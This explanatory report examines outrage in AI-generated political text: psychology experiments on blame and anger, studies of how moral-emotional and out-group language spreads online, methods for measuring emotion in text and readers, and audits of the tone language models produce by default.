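# Outrage in AI-generated political text: how it is produced, what it does to readers and what could limit it

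## Outrage in politics and how language models write

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to continue text and usually train them further to follow instructions. These models can quickly and very cheaply write political text that stirs up anger.

In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) traced a network of YouTube channels on which hired actors, presented as ordinary commentators, read hostile stories about Democratic politicians. Their scripts appeared to come at least partly from language models. These "ghost creators" drew more than 45 million views, and the growth-marketing business linked to them seems to have sought advertising revenue rather than votes.

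Text of this kind can have several effects, and the evidence for each is different. It can hold attention, which platforms count as engagement (views, clicks, comments and shares). It can persuade, which in this field means causing a measured change of opinion. It can also leave people angrier or more hostile. These effects don't always occur together, so someone may share a post in anger without changing their views. Political scientists call dislike of people on the other political side affective polarisation. They often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ideological polarisation, the distance between the two sides' policy positions, can stay the same while dislike grows.

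### What outrage is

Outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, aimed at whoever the angry person holds responsible. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used a version of this definition that people could apply to single tweets. Under their definition, a writer expresses outrage when they react to a violation of their own morals, feel something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blame someone or want them punished.

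Outrage differs from other unpleasant emotions, such as fear and sadness, in that it needs a culprit. Fear is about a threat that may still arrive, and sadness is about a loss that nobody may have caused. The difference shows up in text. Brady and colleagues ran their outrage classifier and a general classifier of negative sentiment on the same 26,000 tweets, and the results were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.11.

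Incivility is a rude manner of writing that includes insults, name-calling and mockery. It often accompanies outrage, but a polite report on a fraud can also outrage readers, and many insults express no moral complaint. Rage bait is content made to provoke anger because anger brings views, comments and shares. This definition depends on the author's motive, so the same sentence could be rage bait from one author and sincere protest from another.

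Anger is also a normal and often justified part of democratic politics. Brady and colleagues point out that outrage moves people to punish wrongdoing and helps start collective action for social change. If an official took bribes, anger at the official is reasonable, and the article that caused it may be good journalism. Anger becomes a problem when the wrong never happened, or when the text blames someone who had no part in it.

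### What makes a message anger people

Psychologists often explain the difference between anger and fear with appraisal theory, the theory that emotions follow from how people evaluate (appraise) a situation. The same event can therefore produce different emotions in people who interpret it differently. Rebasso (2023) applied the theory to political messages in *Feeling within reason*.

A reader who learns that there are pesticides in the local river quickly judges how certain the cause and consequences are, whether people had control over what happened, and whether somebody else is responsible. If the reader judges that the harm is certain, that people could have prevented it and that a chemical company is to blame, the theory predicts anger. If the consequences are unclear and nobody seems able to do much, it predicts anxiety, whether or not anyone is to blame. New information can change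 these judgements, and the emotion should change with them. A reader who finds out that a freak flood caused the spill, for example, has less reason to be angry.

Anger can also reinforce itself. Earlier research that Rebasso reviews found that angry people are more likely to feel certain about what will happen next, rely more on mental shortcuts, look for less new information and tend to favour punishment.

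To test whether messages can set off the process, Rebasso ran two survey experiments in the Netherlands, in June 2020 and May 2021, with 1,842 and 1,325 participants. The hypotheses and analyses for both were preregistered. Participants read five short information sheets on issues such as painkiller addiction, river pollution and refugees. Each sheet opened with a fixed title and sentence, followed by three statements that varied at random. These presented the consequences as clear or unclear, presented the problem as controllable or not, and either named a culprit or described the problem in general terms. The culprit version of the sheet on falling vaccination rates, for example, blamed "the reckless parents who do not vaccinate their children", while the other version called the decline a problem for everyone. Participants then picked the emotions they felt from a list and rated the strength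 of each on a slider.

The table gives the effects on anger across all issues, in standard deviations.

| What the message conveyed | 2020 experiment | 2021 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Positive, not significant | 0.07 |
| High human control | No effect | −0.05 |
| A named culprit | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| All three together | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Blaming a culprit produced most of the anger. Adding certainty and control to the blame had no further effect, although the theory predicts that all three together should produce the most anger. The control statements did not increase anger even after Rebasso rewrote them for the second experiment to be about power over the future instead of whether people could have prevented the problem.

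The anxiety predictions did worse. Participants reported about twice as much anxiety as anger in both experiments, but neither low certainty nor low control raised anxiety overall. The only fairly consistent result was that naming a culprit lowered anxiety (by 0.10 standard deviations in the first experiment), which the theory does not predict. Rebasso suggests that anxiety may be a response to problems where it is unclear who is responsible.

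These effects are small, and they come from reading a few sentences once. Rebasso compares the 2020 figure for blame with a meta-analysis in which media frames shifted negative emotions by about 0.1 standard deviations. The 2021 figure is slightly below that. Rebasso expects repeated exposure to have a larger effect, which is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. In 2020 blame had no significant effect on the refugee issue, the only one of the five that Dutch parties had already fought over, so people may be harder to move where their feelings are settled. The word "reckless" is itself loaded, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger in the vaccination case came from the blame and how much from the insult.

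Still, the result means that a text can push readers towards anger by giving them someone to blame, even if it contains few or no angry words.

### Why outrage spreads

Most of what researchers know about how outrage spreads comes from posts written by people, largely before chatbots were common. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used word lists to count moral words, emotional words, and words on both lists, such as "hate", which the field calls moral-emotional. Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets (17% to 24%, depending on the topic), after adjusting for factors such as the author's follower count. The increase compounds, so three such words would be associated with roughly 1.7 times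 as many retweets. For gun control and climate change, the association was stronger among people who shared the author's politics.

In the same data, the link between anger and sharing varied by topic. Anger went with more sharing on climate change but less on same-sex marriage, where the mood at the time was celebratory and positive moral-emotional words did best. Sadness went with less sharing on all three topics.

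Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the finding from the original data, then applied the method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects from COVID-19 to Brexit. The effect appeared in only two of the six. Those two were also the only ones where they could add the original control variables, and with the controls the effect remained in one. The researchers also tested a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z occur in a tweet. It predicted sharing in four of the six collections, and in five it did better than moral-emotional words alone. They argued that correlations are easy to find in very large datasets, and that the one between moral-emotional words and sharing did not justify a causal interpretation.

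The original lead author's team replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). Their preregistered replication on 849,266 messages found 15% more sharing per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 19%. The association therefore looks real, but smaller than it first seemed. More correlational evidence cannot settle whether the words cause the sharing.

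Whether the effect appears may also depend on how people assign blame. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a 2025 study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional wording spread widely when a controversy centred on individuals. The effect weakened and could even reverse when the controversy concerned structural questions of governance. These findings fit the Dutch experiments fairly well, though the Chinese study measured sharing and the Dutch experiments measured feelings.

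References to political opponents predict shares on social media much more strongly than moral vocabulary does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted references to the other side, such as politicians' names and labels like "leftist". Each reference was associated with 67% higher odds of a share, compared with 10% for each moral-emotional word. The increase for each reference to opponents was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. References to the author's own side had no reliable effect. Posts about opponents also drew far more "angry" reactions on Facebook, the study's closest measure of readers' feelings, though clicking an icon is weak evidence of what someone feels.

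Rathje and colleagues note that their results are correlational and come from the United States in the years before the 2020 election. The pattern also does not hold in every situation. In *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied group threats during the 2024 US presidential campaign and found that solidarity with one's own side can drive engagement too. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tried to go beyond correlation using 43,932 headlines, and report that negative wording and group labels each add to how much people read.

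Likes and shares can influence the people who write posts as well as those who read them. In their study of social learning, Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, that user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The daily effect is small but could accumulate. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own views. They also responded less to likes, perhaps because they had already learned their network's norms.

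Two experiments with 120 participants each support the idea that likes influence how much outrage people post. Participants scrolled through a mock Twitter feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, aiming to collect likes. Those who earned more likes for outrage gradually chose it more often. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and shifted towards those instead. Both experiments measured what participants chose to post, so they cannot show that anyone became angrier.

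### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is usually e^(sᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where sᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely token, so drafts resemble one another more than they do at a higher temperature.

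The scores come from training. Developers show the model large amounts of human writing and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. That writing includes furious editorials, campaign speeches and comment threads as well as encyclopaedias. After "The minister's decision was", both "postponed" and "shameful" are possible continuations. Tone can influence which one the model produces, and it can enter at three points.

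The simplest way to get outrage from a language model is to ask for it. The model continues a text that includes whatever the user types, so a request for an angry post makes angry words more likely from the first line. Users can also supply a finished message and ask for emotional framing, which means rewording the message to evoke a feeling while keeping its claims and reasoning the same. An instruction affects only the conversation that contains it.

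Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Developers can train a model on chosen examples, which moves its default style towards theirs. They can also have people or another model pick the better of two answers, then train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Companies use these methods to make their assistants helpful and even-tempered, but the same methods can train a model towards other preferences, including an audience's approval. The model then uses the resulting tone without being asked to.

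Finally, an operator can generate many versions of a post and keep the angriest, which requires only access to the model. If one draft in ten is as angry as the operator wants, the chance of getting at least one such draft from *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty. Reading all those drafts would be tedious for a person, but an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts, here for anger) can sort them. An operator can also post several versions and repeat whichever gets the most views.

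### What AI changes

Political anger existed before any of this, and so did the business of profiting from it. Tani notes that entrepreneurs were already selling political division during the 2016 US campaign, and sees the scale and ease of doing so as what is new.

The most obvious change is in cost. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) found that using AI for scripts, images and sound lowers production costs and makes high-volume output possible. A Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) described more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels hostile to Britain's Labour Party. Together, the channels had produced over 56,000 videos, using AI scripts among other methods.

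Producing many versions of a story quickly makes it easier to find the ones that get engagement. A person on Twitter adjusts to likes by a few percent from one day to the next. Someone with a language model can produce calm and angry versions of a story, and others for different audiences, within minutes of the news breaking, and by evening drop those that get little engagement. Varying the text does take some effort, though. The ghost creators' scripts repeated whole phrases from channel to channel, which helped researchers connect the channels.

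Political parties and influence operations can use the same tools to write their material. An influence operation is an organised, covert attempt to sway public opinion, often behind false identities. AI companies' safety frameworks use a separate term, harmful manipulation, for influence that exploits people's emotions or biases against their own interests. An angry leaflet that a party signs, about something that really happened, is not necessarily either.

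## How emotion in a text and in its readers is measured

A political post can express anger, readers can perceive anger in it, and readers can feel angry after reading it. Researchers need a different method to measure each, and a result about one doesn't apply to the others. For example, a dry remark about a minister's expenses might contain no angry words but sound furious to most readers and amuse the minister's opponents.

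Measures of expressed emotion depend on what careful readers perceive, because somebody has to interpret the words. Researchers usually write a definition, train annotators (people who label texts) to apply it, and treat the annotators' shared judgement as the correct answer.

The emotion readers see in a text can also differ from what the writer felt. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, messaged people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about US politics and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other social media users then read the tweets without the writers' names and guessed the answers. In all three studies, these observers rated the writers' outrage about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the writers did, while their guesses about happiness showed no reliable bias. Observers may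 see outrage because they expect it online, or writers may write more angrily than they feel, but the researchers could not fully separate the two explanations.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. The researchers compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the outsiders' labels and the writers' own ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The language models did better than the people overall, mainly because they picked up more of the emotions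 that writers reported. Some writers had marked their posts as neutral even though the wording was plainly emotional.

### Word lists

The simplest way to score a text for emotion is to count how many of its words appear on a set list. The 2017 study of moral-emotional words and retweets used this method. Anyone can see why a text got its score, and a computer can process millions of posts with little computing power.

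Some lists also give each word a strength. Periñán-Pascual (2025), in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Interpreting Emotions*, analysed 631 YouTube comments about Brexit with SentiWordNet, a dictionary that gives each meaning of a word a positivity and a negativity score between 0 and 1. A word counted as negative if its negativity was at least 0.375 and higher than its positivity. A cut-off of 0.25 or less included many words that were mostly neutral, and a cut-off of 0.5 or more left few words. The amount of emotion measured with a word list therefore depends partly on the cut-off.

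Word lists also ignore context. Szabó, Ring and colleagues (2026), in *Political emotionalization in large text corpora*, point out that such lists miss negation, irony and sarcasm, and do not distinguish "sick" meaning ill from "sick" meaning exciting. "There is nothing shameful about this" scores as moral-emotional because it contains "shameful". Word lists can also miss a text that blames a culprit without using any listed word, and this error matters more for measuring outrage.

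### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples. People label a set of texts, and software adjusts a statistical model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then test the model on labelled texts it was not trained on.

Brady and colleagues built an outrage classifier for their study of social learning, starting with 16,000 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. Five liberals and five conservatives judged each tweet. Trained experts labelled another 10,000 tweets about four other controversies. The classifier agreed with the human labels 75% of the time. Replacing one of eight experts with the classifier barely changed the reliability of the group's ratings (0.87 instead of 0.88), but this is a fairly easy test to pass because one rater in eight has little influence on an average. Brady and colleagues warn that the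 classifier may do worse on other platforms and topics, and say researchers should recheck it on each new sample.

Other classifiers detect basic emotions, and researchers have to construct outrage from them. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) defined outrage in replies as anger plus disgust, then repeated the analysis with the dedicated outrage classifier and got essentially the same result. This method may not work everywhere. Szabó and colleagues trained a model to find five emotions in political sentences in seven European languages, and ran it on 5.2 million sentences from the Hungarian parliament. It labelled 29% of them as angry and fewer than 0.1% as disgusted. Adding the two would therefore measure almost only anger, which the researchers defined broadly to include irony, sarcasm and grievances of every kind.

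That model scored 0.81 to 0.82 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly) with recall (the share of texts that should be flagged that the model did flag). Experts also reviewed its output, and the researchers retrained it until it reached at least 75% accuracy for every emotion in every language. Both checks have weaknesses. The labelled data included machine translations and sentences written by GPT-4, which may be easier to classify than real speeches, and reviewers who see a model's answer before giving their own may tend to accept it.

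### Checking a classifier: rage bait on Japanese X

*From Detection to Characterization* (Qi, Ito and colleagues, September 2026) gives an example of fuller validation. The researchers wanted to find rage bait among millions of Japanese posts on X. They gave GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, a definition of rage bait and 20,000 random posts, and it labelled 822 (4.11%) as rage bait. Since that was too few to train a good classifier, they trained a rough one and used it to pick out 30,000 likely candidates, which GPT-5.4 mini then labelled. This gave them 9,279 rage-bait posts, which they matched with an equal number of other posts.

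Two crowdworkers then labelled 200 of these posts without seeing GPT's answers. They agreed with each other on 78.5% of posts and with GPT on about 75%. GPT had labelled half of the posts as rage bait, so two raters guessing at random would agree about half the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.57 between the crowdworkers and 0.50 between each crowdworker and GPT. GPT was almost as good a second rater as another person, but people often disagree on this question.

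The final classifier, a majority vote of three models, reached 84% accuracy on 2,000 posts held back for testing. But GPT had supplied the correct answers for that test, so the figure measures how well the classifier imitates GPT. Its agreement with people could well be lower. The crowdworkers' labels are also ambiguous. They were instructed to consider whether the author seemed to want to provoke, whether the post angered them personally and whether it would anger others, but they gave only a single yes or no, so it is unclear which of these a "yes" refers to.

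### Why toxicity is a poor stand-in for outrage

Toxicity scores also come from classifiers. The Perspective API, a well-known tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion. Such scores are convenient for moderators and tempting for anyone who wants a ready-made measure of anger.

They measure politeness, though, and a polite text can enrage people. In the Japanese study, GPT and both crowdworkers labelled one post as rage bait although it contains no insults or swearing. Its writer asks why people who call themselves neither left-wing nor right-wing are almost always right-wing. A rude text can be a joke between friends, or a crude nickname for a politician that mostly makes people laugh.

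*Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* used separate tools for toxicity and moral outrage, and found more of both in the tweets of users with greater exposure to misinformation from politicians and other elites. Toxicity and outrage are still different things, and the difference is important for AI-written text because developers train their assistants to be courteous. A model that never insults anyone could get a low toxicity score while producing accusations that make readers furious.

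### Language models as judges

To use an LLM as a judge, researchers give it a definition and a text and ask for a label or a score, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT. The judge needs no training examples of its own. It can take account of negation, irony and some background knowledge, and researchers can switch it from measuring anger to measuring populism by rewriting the instructions. But its scores can also change when someone rewords the instructions or the provider updates the model.

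People are an imperfect standard for testing these judges because they often disagree with each other. In *The Pulse of Mood Online* (2024), five annotators labelled 850 tweets after two training sessions, and their kappas averaged about 0.42 for emotions and 0.30 for moral categories. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), agreement was 0.31 on whether arguments expressed the intended emotion. Agreement was much higher in *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), where two annotators with a background in linguistics reached 0.71 on whether a passage moralises. A judge that agrees with people at 0.4 might be as good as a human annotator on one task and clearly worse on another, so studies need to report how well people agree with each other.

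The judge may sometimes be right when it disagrees with the annotators. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) looked at posts in which language models had found much more moral content than annotators had, and an independent expert sided with the models in most cases. This is good evidence that people overlook moral content, but weaker evidence that the models are better overall, because the expert checked only posts where the models had found more.

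Judges can also match the average reader while missing the differences between readers. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) had GPT-4o rate images for how pleasant and how arousing they were. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.81 for arousal, but they varied less across twenty separate runs than people's ratings did. Differences between readers often matter for political text, because an attack on one party may infuriate its supporters and delight its opponents. A single score for "the reader" hides both reactions.

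Any method that uses only text will also miss tone of voice. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes ratings of 627 short clips from Question Time in the Canadian House of Commons. One group of coders read the transcripts and another watched the video. The two groups largely agreed on how positive or negative the speeches were (a correlation of 0.71) but hardly at all on emotional intensity (0.12). This could matter for the ghost creators' videos, since an actor can deliver a mild script with great contempt.

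### From flagged posts to a true percentage

Even a good classifier can badly misestimate the share of posts that express outrage. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 posts are truly outraged, and that a classifier has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 90% of the outraged posts and correctly leaves 95% of the other posts unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
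|---|---|---|---|
| Outraged | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not outraged | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 925 posts, which gives an outrage rate of 9.25%, nearly double the true rate. More than half of the flagged posts are false alarms, even though the classifier labels almost 95% of all posts correctly. Calm posts are so common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the outraged posts do.

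Anyone who knows the error rates can undo this. If *p* is the true share of outraged posts, the flagged share equals sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). Rearranging gives:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected figure here is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425/0.85, or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

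The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If researchers estimate the specificity from 200 calm posts and get 95%, the true value could plausibly be between about 92% and 98%. Over that range, the corrected estimate in this example runs from 1.5% to 8.2%. Hand-labelling more posts narrows this range.

The error rates also have to come from the same kind of text as the posts being counted. On their test set, Qi and colleagues' precision and recall imply a specificity of about 82%. A classifier with that specificity would flag about 18% of posts even if none were rage bait, yet theirs flagged only 6.42% of 17.4 million posts. With these numbers, the formula gives an impossible −17%, probably because around half of the ordinary posts in their labelled data were ones the rough classifier had flagged as suspicious. Such posts are harder to classify than everyday ones, so the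 specificity in real use must be higher. To correct the 6.42%, researchers would need to label a random sample of the 17.4 million posts.

This problem becomes serious when researchers compare human and AI writing. Suppose that 5% of the posts in each group are outraged and that the classifier was trained on human tweets. On human posts it performs as above and reports 9.25%. AI posts may be more polished, so it might catch only 70% of the outraged ones but raise false alarms on just 1% of the rest. It would then report 4.45%, making outrage look about twice as common in human posts even though the true rates are equal. If AI text set off more false alarms instead, the bias would favor the human posts. Researchers can correct for this by having annotators label a random sample from each group without knowing who or what wrote the posts, then adjusting each group's result using its own error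 rates.

Measurements of change over time are somewhat more reliable, as Brady and colleagues note about their own classifier. If true outrage rises from 5% to 10% and the error rates stay the same, the example classifier's estimate rises from 9.25% to 13.5%, which slightly understates the change but gets the direction right. This no longer holds if the posts become different in kind, for example because more people start using AI to write them.

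### Asking readers what they feel

None of these tools measures how a text affects its readers. To find that out, researchers usually ask the readers, as Rebasso did. In *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, a Dutch study of the dispute over the blackface character Zwarte Piet, participants rated how much anger, contempt and disgust they felt "toward the group and their statements". The three ratings were consistent enough to combine into one score (a reliability of 0.81, where 1 is the maximum).

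Questions about anger are more useful when they name a target. Someone who reads a manipulative article about immigrants may report strong anger because it succeeded in making them angry at immigrants, or because they are angry at whoever wrote it. Answers to "how angry are you?" don't distinguish between the two.

The feeling thermometer measures a more settled attitude. Researchers calculate affective polarisation by subtracting a respondent's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. If someone gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 30, the gap is 50. If they give 79 and 26 after reading an article, the gap is 53. Affective polarisation has risen by 3 points, but the reader now feels cooler towards both parties, which a study that reports only the gap would not show. If the gap grew by 1 point among similar people who read something else, the estimated effect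 of the article is 2 points.

The wording of a thermometer question also matters. In another experiment in their overperception study, Brady and colleagues showed each participant one of two mock Twitter feeds. The people who wrote the tweets had reported equal outrage in both feeds, but one feed contained tweets that earlier observers had judged much angrier than the writers said they were.

| Feed | Own side | Other side | Gap |
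|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage strongly overperceived | 75.07 | 15.64 | 59.43 |
| Outrage perceived more accurately | 56.12 | 48.23 | 7.89 |

Participants rated how they thought the people in the feed felt about each side, and the gaps in those ratings differ by 51.54 points. That would be a very large effect on anyone's own feelings, but the experiment did not show that participants' own feelings changed.

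### Watching what readers do

Researchers can collect shares, comments and reactions in huge numbers without a survey, but these are indirect evidence of emotion. McLoughlin and Brady (2024) note that expressing outrage can signal loyalty to a political group or broadcast a moral stance, and *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* treats it as an open question whether outrage online is a performance or comes from real emotion. Silence is just as ambiguous, since an angry reader may close the app without responding.

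Qi and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on replies and found anger in 26.6% of those to rage bait, compared with 4.3% of those to other posts. This fits the idea that rage bait makes people angry, but the two groups of posts were mostly about different topics. Party politics and discrimination draw angrier replies than cartoons and holiday photos do, however the post is worded. People who reply are also a small and probably unusual part of the audience.

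Physiological measures don't rely on what people say or post. Electrodes on the skin can record sweating, heart rate monitors can detect arousal, and sensors on the face can detect slight frowning. These responses appear within seconds and are difficult to fake. But sweating and a faster pulse also accompany fear and excitement, and a frown can mean concentration, so researchers generally also need self-reports to tell which emotion they have recorded. The need for laboratory equipment also keeps samples small.

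### Demand effects, delays and baselines

Participants in an experiment may work out its purpose and adjust their answers to fit, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who reads about a villain and then sees a slider marked "anger" can guess what the researchers expect. Asking about several emotions helps disguise the purpose. A comparison group that answers the same questions helps researchers account for the effect, unless the angrier text makes the purpose more obvious.

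Most experiments measure emotions within minutes of reading, when they are strongest. Only a later survey can distinguish anger that fades within hours from a lasting dislike of the other party. Follow-up surveys are expensive, and their results can be misleading if the angriest participants are less likely to come back.

The hardest problem may be deciding what to compare an angry text with, because there is often no neutral version. A plain report that an official stole from a hospital will make people angry, and removing everything that angers them would remove the story. Suppose readers average 2 on a seven-point anger scale before reading, 3.5 after a plain report and 4 after an outraged rewrite. The rewrite raised anger by 2 points in total, but 1.5 of those points came from the news of the theft. Comparing the rewrite with the plain report isolates the effect of the angry wording,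 which is half a point.

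## Tests of what models write, by default and when asked for emotion

To judge how much outrage a language model adds to political text, researchers need to know what it writes when nobody asks for anger. They have given models political material and scored what they wrote, and they have looked for changes in online discussion after ChatGPT came out.

### Continuing and answering climate posts

In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change. The models were Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one task, the model received a post with no instructions and replied to it. In the other, it continued the post as if it were the author. A classifier then scored the original and the new text for six emotions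 and for neutrality.

The replies were mostly neutral. Gemma replied neutrally to more than half of the angry Reddit comments, and to more than half of the fearful, sad, disgusted and joyful ones. Continuations kept more of the original emotion. Gemma's continuations of angry comments were angry 34% of the time, and its continuations of fearful comments were fearful 38% of the time. Claude and Llama 3.3 tended more towards neutral text than Llama 3 did.

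A model writes replies in the assistant's own voice and continuations in somebody else's. Anyone using a model to write political posts wants text in somebody else's voice, so the continuations are the better guide to what they would get.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models weaken negative emotion, but their paper contradicts itself on anger. They write in the discussion section that anger and fear increased in most cases, and in the limitations section that the share of angry text rose in all of them. Anger could become both more common and weaker if models wrote more mildly angry texts and fewer furious ones. The statistical tests can't settle the question because all seven rows of Reddit results reappear under different emotions in the Twitter half of the table, so at least one half must be mislabelled. Gemma does seem to have tended somewhat towards anger, giving angry replies to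 21% of disgusted Reddit comments and 14% of surprised ones.

The study also lacks a human comparison. If people had continued the same angry posts, many of their continuations might have been calmer too. Part of the drop in anger could also be measurement error. Some posts count as angry only because the classifier overrated their anger, and it is unlikely to make the same error on a second text about the same subject.

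### Posts about nine crises

*The Algorithmic Caricature* (Gunjan, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026), a later audit, found that AI posts were more negative than posts collected from social media. The researchers used ChatGPT to write 566,936 posts about nine crises and compared them with 1,222,470 posts from Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and YouTube. They call the collected posts "observed" instead of human because some may be from bots or written with AI assistance. They measured sentiment with VADER, a word-list tool that scores text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), and toxicity with a classifier that scores it from 0 to 1.

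| Event | Sentiment, observed | Sentiment, ChatGPT | Toxicity, observed | Toxicity, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 pandemic | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Black Lives Matter protests, 2020 | −0.077 | −0.285 | 0.154 | 0.002 |
| US election, 2020 | 0.012 | −0.360 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Capitol attack, 2021 | −0.017 | −0.382 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| US abortion ruling, 2022 | 0.053 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 0.003 |
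| US midterm elections, 2022 | 0.065 | −0.080 | 0.032 | 0.069 |
| US election, 2024 | 0.067 | −0.412 | 0.082 | 0.313 |
| Utah shooting, 2025 | −0.035 | −0.262 | 0.098 | 0.014 |
| US-Iran war, 2026 | −0.180 | −0.467 | 0.140 | 0.038 |
| All events | 0.018 | −0.215 | 0.082 | 0.079 |

ChatGPT's posts were more negative for eight of the nine events. The exception was the Supreme Court ruling that ended the national right to abortion. The researchers suspect that their formal, legal prompts led ChatGPT to write measured text about it.

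Average toxicity was almost the same in both groups, but there were large differences between topics, in opposite directions. ChatGPT's posts were more toxic than observed posts about the three elections and the Capitol attack, and less toxic about everything else. Its posts about the Black Lives Matter protests contained almost no toxicity. Gunjan and colleagues hypothesize that safety training suppresses hostility on some subjects, while the model exaggerates the combative language of elections.

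The prompts could also explain it. The researchers gave ChatGPT a political role or stance for some events but not others. Asking a model to write as a committed partisan comes close to asking for hostility, so these results only partly show what it writes by default.

Sentiment is also a poor measure of anger, since even a calm sentence about the number of people killed in a war scores as negative.

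The clearest finding is that ChatGPT's posts were more alike than the observed posts. Their sentiment varied less, and the standard deviation of their length was 11 words, compared with 56. They used fewer names and local details and more abstract or dramatic ideological language, so the researchers call the result a caricature. Other work on simulated political users describes similar problems. Nudo (2025) describes a trade-off between matching a real user's behaviour and exaggerating some of its features. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) warns that simulated reactions can differ from real ones, especially for fear and anger.

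The two main studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues measured particular emotions in text that started from a real post, while Gunjan and colleagues measured negativity in posts that ChatGPT wrote from scratch about crises. A solemn post about damage to democracy could be neutral by the first measure and negative by the second. Together, the results fit a default tone that is often gloomy but not often furious, though elections are a likely exception.

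### How training could calm the tone

Developers can make a model calmer without trying to reduce anger. When they train an assistant on people's preferences, a second model learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters prefer. Raters generally want useful, polite answers, and they rarely choose a furious answer to an ordinary question.

In the standard version of this method, training ideally makes a text's probability proportional to its earlier probability times e^(r/β), where *r* is the text's score and β sets how closely the trained model must stay to the original. Suppose 30% of the posts a model would write on some subject are angry, each angry post scores one point lower than a calm one, and β is 0.5. Training then divides the odds of an angry post by e², or about 7.4, which leaves 5.5% of posts angry. Real training only approximates this result, but the example shows how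 a modest preference can remove most of the anger.

The same process can make models good at writing angry text on request. Raters also reward answers that follow instructions, so they favor an angry draft when someone asks for an angry letter to the council.

Some evidence about what training does comes from a model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate". They recorded the model's internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a pattern specific to each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. The "angry" vector makes words like "rage" and "fury" more likely and words like "exciting" less likely.

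Anthropic's summary of this research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the model acquires these patterns during its initial training on human text. Later training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" activate more strongly, and intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" activate less strongly.

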